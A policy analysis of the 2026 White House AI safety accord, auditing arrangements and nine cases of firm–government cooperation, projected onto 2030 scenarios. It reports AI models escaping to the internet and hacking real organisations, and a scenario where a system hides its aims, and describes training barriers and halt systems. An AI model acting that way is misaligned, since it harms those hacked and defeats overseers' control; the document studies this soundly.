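Alarm about AI also produced some unusual alliances in Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their AI bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, other senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That draft would have used law to reach step 4 on the scale of depth, whereas OpenAI had staggered the release of GPT-5.6 after a request.

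Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the morning of 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even be able to introduce a bill before the election.

Later that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets any senator stop a bill by objecting. The bill would have made safety reviews mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that, according to Warner's office, the Republican Ted Cruz objected. One objection is little evidence of how the bill would have done in an ordinary vote. But the Senate was about to leave Washington until after the election, so the firms faced no immediate prospect of a federal law.

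The House was not about to act either. Speaker Mike Johnson said that an earlier House AI task force's legislative proposals were out of date and that consensus was "elusive". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described Johnson's position that day as a pledge of "steady hands" but no legislation.

The threat of regulation was weak in September but likely to grow. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. In the bargaining model, a likely change in control of Congress in January could make a voluntary promise worthwhile for a firm in September. The firm could also cite the promise when new committees began asking questions.

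### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the accord. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to technical systems;
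2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts. Managers keep the books, internal auditors check the managers, an outside accounting firm checks the result, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. The main advantage of this arrangement is that directors can learn about problems from more than one source. Executives at OpenAI could set aside a warning from their own staff, but under the accord the same warning should also reach directors, who can overrule the executives.

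How well this works depends on the directors. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors who oversee him need his support to keep their seats.

Audits of company accounts also have legal backing that the accord lacks. A company listed on an American stock exchange must publish its auditor's opinion, and a federal board inspects such companies' auditors. None of the accord's four commitments requires a firm to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may eventually make audits comparable.

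The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". A firm that publicly lied about having an auditor might still face action for deceiving consumers, but the accord's standards for the controls are so general that it would be hard to prove a firm had broken its word. Rugaber and colleagues report that the firms were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before, as in 2023.

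The accord leaves room for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time and that the firms commit to them in any case. People close to the accord already interpret it differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu reads as a declaration that the job was done. Supporters of a law can cite the sentence on codification as agreement in principle, and opponents can use it to argue that the firms should have time to show that voluntary steps work.

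### Zuckerberg's draft

The idea for the accord came from a firm. About a week before the signing, Zuckerberg discussed it with Johnson, who sat next to him at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to Semafor and Politico reporting cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch, where Huang helped gather support. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

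As speaker, Johnson, who sat next to Zuckerberg at dinner, largely decides which bills the House votes on. That would make him an especially useful contact for a firm hoping to replace a law with a voluntary arrangement, though nobody has reported that Zuckerberg asked him to hold back legislation.

The state visit was the occasion for the conversation, but agreement between the United States and China doesn't seem to have motivated it. Around the time of the accord, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The firms' promises concern their own boards and auditors and don't depend on what other countries do.

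Meta's authorship probably helps explain the accord's mild terms. The company had refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, partly because it found the code too demanding. Zuckerberg told reporters he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to", and an accord meant for every firm can require little more than the most reluctant one will accept. Manzini's model of group bargaining predicts this result.

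Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Neither company's reasons are known. Hostility to oversight probably doesn't explain Microsoft's decision, since the company had a testing agreement with CAISI and signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Nvidia signed, although it is mainly a chip supplier. If six signatures are enough to reduce the pressure for a law, Microsoft and Amazon benefit without having to hire anyone.

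### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton used to chair the SEC, which regulates company accounts, so he knows how corporate audits work and how they fail.

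One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Defense Department's negotiator in the contract dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has to discuss its safety controls with someone it was still fighting in court. That could make the company less willing to volunteer bad news, especially since the accord doesn't require it to share any.

The accord contained no dates. The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives these dates. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns.

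| Deadline | What each firm should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish, and who will see it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the full controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
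| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether it will happen, since this is only an aim |

The accord's deadlines make it easier for outsiders to check. They can ask each firm to name its auditor, and any firm without one by New Year's Day will have missed a deadline it publicly accepted. The Seoul commitments were easy to check because they also set dates.

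The order of the steps is less reassuring. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for settling the minimum standards, so an auditor may start work with no standards to measure the controls against. It could use the month to help write them, but it would then be judging its own work. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the end of January, probably before any auditor has finished, so at first the directors may hear only from company staff.

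The government can also use the task force to discuss other dangers with the firms. At the December meeting, both sides repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Firms can warn officials early about such discoveries, which may be as useful as the audits.

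### Who could do the audits

Two of the six firms already had outside assessors. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

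OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026):

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception;
- METR;
- Transluce, which develops tools for examining how models behave;
- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

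Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Like those examiners, METR staff inside the company can follow a problem for months and speak to the people who caused it. But bank examiners work for a government agency that can demand documents and punish the bank. METR has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it, and its main sanction is to publish what it finds or to leave.

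The right to publish therefore matters more here than it would for a regulator. Redactions can be reasonable, since a report that explained exactly how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape. The arrangements would be more convincing if the assessors could say publicly how much a firm had removed and whether the missing parts would change a reader's opinion.

These organisations could serve under the accord, which allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. But testing a model and auditing a firm's controls require different skills. A tester tries to make the model hack or deceive, while an auditor checks, for example, whether the test network was sealed, whether anyone read the alerts, and how long the company took to respond. Accounting and security firms are experienced at auditing controls but mostly new to testing models. A good audit of a frontier developer would probably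 need both testers and auditors.

There may also be too few auditors. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX need them by the end of December too, and METR already works inside two of their competitors. An organisation that examines several firms can notice when one is unusually careless, but a mistake in its methods would affect all of them.

An auditor may overlook problems at a company that pays it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, and it missed or tolerated the fraud that destroyed Enron a year later. The accord requires the auditor to be independent but lets each signatory choose its own. A rule against auditors selling other services to the companies they audit would help, as would a minimum term, so that a company couldn't drop its auditor after one bad report.

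If the signatories keep to their schedule, they will have a year of practice before Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, and state officials will have some real examples to draw on when they decide what counts as a proper audit.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord while training and evaluation of the company's most capable models were paused. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended on 1 October. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on 18 August, according to Axios.

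*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports that the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

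No government or auditor is known to have ordered OpenAI's 11-day pause, so it falls outside the scale of depth. But it did more to prevent another escape than anything the six firms had promised by then, because OpenAI stopped the dangerous work and rebuilt the system around it. It also shows that a leading developer can stop for that long without disaster, even while rivals are moving fast.

The pause was a limited form of restraint. OpenAI continued its commercial work and announced new products on the day of the accord. An 11-day stop to repair a fault is also much smaller than the industry-wide slowdown Amodei wanted. OpenAI itself judged when the repairs were good enough. An outside assessor could have given the public some reason to trust that judgement, but the agreements with the four organisations came six weeks later.

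### Can firms police themselves?

Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the firms understood the need for it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because much of the harm from a firm's unsafe decisions falls on the public. For example, a model that hacks a hospital harms the patients first, so the firm will spend less on prevention than the patients would want.

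Defenders of the accord have some good replies. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, said that it is meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, which includes finding better ways to make models safe. The firms also agreed on it quickly, within about a week of the state dinner, while Congress had argued about AI for more than three years without passing a general safety law. External audits are an improvement on the self-assessments in the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme.

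Trump's own defence is weaker. He told reporters that it was very hard for someone from outside to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But his administration's testers at CAISI do this as their job, and they succeeded with ChatGPT Agent. If outsiders couldn't understand a frontier model, the external audits promised in the accord would also be pointless.

Liability may put pressure on the firms before Congress does. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack, Duball reports. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating California's computer-fraud law and argue that it is responsible even if its agent acted autonomously. If they win, firms will have a strong financial reason to keep their controls working, whatever the accord requires. But plaintiffs may also be able to obtain an auditor's report and use it against the firm, which would give the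 firm a reason to ask its auditor for a narrow investigation or a vaguely worded result.

### Does the accord protect large firms?

Six large companies will meet to write the standards, which may one day become law. Smaller developers are not included. They were already unhappy about the secrecy of August's voluntary testing framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). If the six companies settle on expensive procedures, a law based on them could keep new competitors out.

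Suppose a proper audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The larger firm might welcome a rule requiring audits even if the rule did nothing for safety.

The accord binds only the firms that signed it, so for now it places no burden on small developers. It also does little to burden the signatories' competitors, because each signatory writes its own minimum standards. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would have asked for something stricter. The signatories mostly gain goodwill at the White House and an argument against harsher rules.

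The steps would endanger competition later if Congress required every developer to take them. Legislators could avoid this by copying the revenue threshold in the state laws, which would exempt small laboratories and could bind Microsoft and Amazon along with the six firms that signed.

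## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and what follows for 2030

Firms generally accepted the most oversight where a government could keep their product off the market. Arrangements lasted where a law required them or where the firm kept getting something in return. The table compares the nine cases on the four-step scale: a promise (1), published information (2), access for outside testers (3), and outside power to delay or stop a release (4).

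| Case | Deepest step | What the firm gained | What it stood to lose | Relations between governments | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 2 | Influence over coming rules | Freedom from a future law | Fairly good; the US and China both signed at Bletchley that autumn | Never withdrawn, but reporting faded |
| Summit pledges, 2023–2026 | 2 | Reputation, a say in the rules | Face, if it missed a public deadline | Worse after Seoul, then mixed | Partly; ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories met the deadline |
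| Government testing | 3; step 4 twice in June 2026 | Expert testing, goodwill | An easy next launch | US and UK close, apart from a brief dispute | Yes |
| EU code of practice | 3; the AI Act comes close to 4 | Less paperwork, legal certainty | Up to 3% of turnover | US–EU trade dispute | Yes; the large signatories stayed |
| US state laws | 2; step 3 in Illinois from 2028 | Milder rules than the first bills | More, if a stricter bill passed | Little bearing | One law in force, two about to start |
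| Anthropic and the Defense Department | None; the dispute was about use | It kept its two limits | Contracts and other customers | War with Iran | The contract ended, but testing continued |
| Nvidia's export licences | None; officials check chips, not models | Sales to China | Those same sales | US–China rivalry during a trade truce | Shipments stopped in November 2026 |
| China's registration rules | 4, mainly over content | Permission to launch | The domestic market | Rivalry with the US, some talks | Yes |
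| White House accord, 2026 | 1; step 3 promised | White House support | Freedom from a law under a new Congress | US–China talks days earlier | Too early to tell |

In this table, deeper steps don't coincide with good relations between governments. Step 4 appears in two rival countries, China and the United States in 2026, while the period of friendliest relations produced promises and published documents.

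### Agreement between states, on AI and on other problems

Agreement between states has affected which governments get access to a model. British testers lost early access to new American models in September 2026 because the US government asked two firms to withhold them, though it later relented. At Seoul, states helped by setting a deadline for firms to publish their safety frameworks. In both cases, states influenced firms through a specific permission or deadline.

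Cases in which better relations made a firm more open with its own government are much harder to find. Four American firms published frameworks in February 2025, just as the United States was pulling back from joint declarations. Six large American firms signed the EU's whole code although their government objected to it. The accord is another counterexample. It came three days after Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents, but Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump as saying about cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

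The US–China dialogue could still produce the kind of link GO-Science had in mind. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed on such duties, diplomacy would affect firms through domestic law, because each country would have to impose the duties on its own firms.

Climate, GO-Science's main example of cooperation on other problems, has the least support of any factor. The September summit between Trump and Xi is a better example. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the incident channel came with steps on tariffs, rare earths and military crisis communications, and with a shared position on Iran's nuclear programme. Agreement on AI can therefore accompany agreement on other subjects, though this package required nothing of AI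 firms. China also agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal, so concern for the climate can hardly have linked these agreements.

Trade influences firms more than any other outside issue, and it can be used to strengthen or weaken oversight. Macron wants to use access to markets to make firms accept oversight, while Lutnick used steel tariffs to seek weaker rules in Europe. Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, so if AI talks come to depend on trade talks, both could fail together.

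### Conflict and supply chains

The war in the Middle East didn't prevent new cooperation between AI firms and governments in 2026, which suggests that conflict doesn't generally reduce it. In June the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, called the war "the dominant force shaping the global economic outlook", Fortune (2026) reported. Three more firms had agreed to American testing in May, and OpenAI let officials approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 in June. The war probably didn't cause either step, since officials were mainly worried about what the models could do.

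The best evidence that war matters comes from the Anthropic dispute, where war meant more serious consequences for a firm that was already refusing. No firm in the nine cases started or stopped working with testers because of a war.

Supply chains gave governments leverage over Nvidia, but no government in these cases has traded chips for access to an AI model. The September summit showed that China has similar leverage over the United States. China had restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, and the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it considered appropriate levels. A government that made chips conditional on oversight of foreign developers would have to expect retaliation. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after Trump and Xi met again in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes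 linger*).

### The threat of regulation

The threat of regulation explains more of the differences between the cases in the table than any international factor does. Firms that faced only a possible future law, as with the White House commitments and the accord, made promises and published some information. In the EU and China, where a law already applied, officials gained a right to examine models or power over releases. The bargaining model predicts this pattern because a firm that expects to face a rule anyway gains little by refusing to cooperate.

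In the American states, a strict bill gives firms a reason to support a milder one, so the threat of strict rules can both produce a law and weaken it. Threats also provoke resistance, as when Leading the Future spent money opposing the sponsor of New York's law.

Government testing is the main exception, because it expanded after new federal rules had become less likely. A government's informal power to disrupt a launch may matter as much as its formal threat to regulate.

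### Incidents, alarm and commercial interest

Alarm among officials has so far produced deeper cooperation than alarm among voters. When Anthropic's Mythos worried the White House, more firms agreed to testing and Trump created a process for early access. When the public learned during the summer that AI models had hacked real organisations, the result in September was a set of promises. The difference may be a coincidence, since the comparison rests on one episode of each kind. A plausible explanation is that officials need access to a model when they are worried about it themselves, but politicians need something to announce when voters are worried.

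Public alarm can also lead to a bargain that gives firms something else they want. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the day of the accord, despite local concerns. Team Human, a movement described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), wants much more than an accord and demands an international agreement to slow AI down. If the movement succeeded, public alarm would cause agreement between states, which reverses the order in GO-Science's claim.

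Firms had a commercial interest in all nine cases, so that interest can't by itself explain why some cases went further than others. It better explains which terms firms accept. They were willing to share findings with testers who helped them fix their products, but OpenAI opposed making previews like the one for GPT-5.6 permanent. Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case of a firm giving up immediate revenue, though its reputation for caution also has commercial value.

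Trump expected rivalry to help enforce the accord. "They're going to be policing each other," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in lenient standards. Four of the six signatories had also just dealt with hacking by their own models, which put them in a poor position to accuse others.

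### Fewer safety rules, more security tests

After January 2025, AI firms in the United States faced fewer general safety rules but gave officials more access for security purposes, so a single measure of "the level of cooperation" would hide what changed. The government repealed the duty to report test results, promised not to limit AI and tried to override state laws. It also signed testing agreements with more firms, created a classified process for judging how well models can hack, and intervened in releases twice.

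Rivalry with China helps explain both changes. A government that wants its firms to outcompete China's has a reason to avoid rules that slow them down. It also has a reason to find out whether a new model could help an enemy attack a power grid, and whether anyone could steal the model.

The change in subject also affects who learns the results. Security officials can keep their findings secret, and sometimes they should, because describing a weakness can help an attacker. But the White House kept even its testing framework private, and CAISI stopped publishing evaluations. More cooperation between a firm and its government can therefore leave the public knowing less.

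Security tests don't easily cover subjects such as discrimination, privacy and lost jobs. The 2023 commitments covered bias and privacy, whereas the accord's controls mostly address hacking, weapons and unintended behaviour. A government could receive every frontier model a month before release and still learn nothing about whether employers used the models fairly.

### How far nine cases can go

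These cases are too few to measure the effect of any one factor. Seven factors, each either strong or weak, would give 128 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine. Several factors also changed at once. In early 2025 the United States changed president, repealed its AI order, began to leave the Paris climate agreement and refused to sign a summit declaration. In September 2026 the hacking disclosures, a summit with China and an election campaign all came within a few weeks of the accord.

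The cases also aren't independent. Most are American, and OpenAI and Anthropic appear in seven of them, so something peculiar to either firm could look like a general pattern. The table includes only publicly known cases, so it leaves out any request that a firm quietly refused or that an official decided not to make.

None of the cases involves a war between great powers, a collapse of the chip trade or a fully nationalised AI industry. The findings are least reliable for the 2030 scenarios that come close to these conditions.

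### The five British scenarios

GO-Science scores each scenario in *AI Scenarios 2030* from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, three of which matter most here. A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a low one means that a few dominate it. The global cooperation score measures cooperation among nations and does not cover firms. The last column shows how deeply the nine cases suggest leading firms would cooperate with their home governments, which GO-Science does not estimate.

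| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Global cooperation | Expected depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1: progress slows | 3: the US keeps a narrow lead | 3: competition without major escalation | Step 3, mainly on security |
| Open Frontier | 1: progress slows | 5: many firms and countries compete | 2: US and Chinese spheres of influence | Step 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3: rapid progress continues | 3: several US firms lead | 5: allies share safety standards | Step 3, with step 4 for the riskiest models |
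| Transformation Economy | 3: rapid progress continues | 1: two US firms dominate | 1: other countries depend on the leaders | Step 4 in Washington |
| Take-Off | 5: AI surpasses experts | 2: a US public-private partnership leads | 1: an arms race | Step 4 in form, but the scale barely applies |

The scores come from the scenario headings, and GO-Science's descriptions of its charts sometimes differ from them by about a point. Even a capability score of 1 means systems more capable than those of mid-2026.

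In Slow Burn, an AI market correction in 2028 leaves developers competing on price, and the harm from AI stays limited. Firms would resent the cost of oversight more, and governments would feel less urgency about expanding oversight. But with less money, firms would value public contracts more. The most likely result is something like the American arrangement of 2026, with voluntary testing of models' hacking abilities and existing laws on what firms must publish.

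Open Frontier has far more serious accidents, including rogue AI systems that cause service outages. Alarm would be high, but governments would struggle to turn it into control over releases, because anyone can download the leading open models and no government can recall a downloaded copy. Testers could examine these models without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, so they would learn a lot without the developer's cooperation. With so many developers, each would also be more tempted to leave the burden of voluntary promises to others.

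In Augmented Growth, states agree and firms probably accept a good deal of oversight, so it looks like the best support for the 2023 claim. But in GO-Science's account, earlier accidents and malicious use bring the states together, and those events would also make a domestic law more likely. Agreement between states and cooperation by firms could therefore rise together without either causing the other. It also remains hard to confirm that countries comply with the shared standards.

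In Take-Off, the US government's partnership with the leading American firms gives it exclusive early access to the best systems. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. This arrangement is an extreme form of step 4, but it has no independent overseer, because the government is helping to run the AI race that an overseer would need to slow down. GO-Science gives this scenario, in which the leading system hides its real aims and officials dismiss the warnings, the lowest score for security.

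Deep access doesn't help if the tests can't detect the danger. GO-Science suggests that policymakers consider a shock in which checks agreed between governments and leading laboratories fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses. In that case, a government could reach step 3 or 4 with every firm and still approve a dangerous model.

### Transformation Economy in full

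Transformation Economy is the most useful scenario to work through because the 2023 claim and the nine cases lead to different predictions for it. Global cooperation scores only 1 in this scenario, so the claim suggests firms and governments will cooperate little. The cases suggest the two leading firms would cooperate closely with Washington and much less with everyone else.

From 2029, AI can do most work that can be done remotely. Two American companies hold nearly all the market, and open models are about 18 months behind. The US government uses policy tools to influence the leading firms but doesn't fully own them. In Britain, unemployment reaches recession levels and protesters march against AI, which becomes the decisive political issue. Similar job losses in the United States would probably make an American law more likely too.

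Concentration would make the US government's task easier in one way, since it would have to reach terms with only two companies, and neither could avoid attention by letting the other make a pledge alone. But Washington would depend heavily on both. In 2026 the Defense Department could drop Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were available. With two suppliers, a threat to drop one would be less believable, and that firm might insist on narrow or secret tests in return for its cooperation.

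Britain would have less bargaining power than the firm's home country. In the earlier example, a law costs the firm 120 and a voluntary level x costs x². Suppose the chance of a law is 0.75 in both countries. The firm can't easily leave its home market, so the highest level it will accept there is still about 9.5. But it can leave Britain, and if losing its British sales would cost 20, it would leave rather than pay 120 to comply with a British law. Its expected loss from refusing is then only 15, so it will accept no more than about 3.9.

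Heavy use of AI in Britain would make the market more valuable to the firm. If British sales were worth 40, the ceiling would rise to about 5.5. But heavy use would also make a withdrawal more painful for Britain, so officials might hesitate to pass the law. At p = 0.25, the ceiling would fall to about 3.2, even with sales worth 40.

The US government could also overrule any British deal, as it briefly did in September 2026. British testers might keep step 3 access, but only while the US government approved. GO-Science expects access to the most advanced systems to depend in some cases on a country's geopolitical alignment, and it expects Britain's trade position to weaken it in negotiations. A British policy that relies on early voluntary access would therefore look much weaker here than in Augmented Growth.

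American oversight in this scenario would probably cover hacking, misuse and theft. The tests would not cover unemployment, the voters' main complaint. Firms might try to ease it by funding retraining or local services, much as they offered support to schools near data centres in 2026.

Three developments would undermine this forecast. The two firms might use their importance to the economy to refuse further demands, or a new American government might decide that any oversight helps China. GO-Science also raises the possibility that the United States will nationalise its leading AI companies by 2040, which would replace cooperation with direct control.

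### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers only capability. In its four trajectories, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The last three match GO-Science's fairly closely. For example, if progress continues, AI in 2030 would complete professional tasks that take a person about a month, according to both studies.

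That match isn't independent confirmation. GO-Science lists a Hamish Hobbs among the outside experts who helped with its report, and both studies use the same measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

In the OECD's stall scenario, the best systems stay at roughly the level of October 2025, when the OECD's evidence ends. GO-Science has no equivalent scenario. Models have already improved since then, but progress could still stall later. That would weaken the case for testing each new model before release, because new models would bring few new dangers. Governments would have more reason to monitor how people used existing models. Firms might find this oversight cheaper, since it wouldn't delay a launch.

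If AI development accelerated, a developer could use a powerful system internally for months, including to build its successor, before offering it to customers. A test just before release would come too late, as it would have in the hacking accidents of 2026. Outsiders would need access while the firm was still training the system and using it privately. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is a small step towards this, but most of the cooperation in the nine cases concerns models that firms have released or are about to release.

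Neither study estimates how likely its futures are. GO-Science considers probabilities outside the scope of its work, and the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. Three of the five British scenarios score 1 or 2 for global cooperation, but this doesn't make poor cooperation 60% likely, because GO-Science chose the scenarios to be different from one another and expects the real future to combine parts of several.
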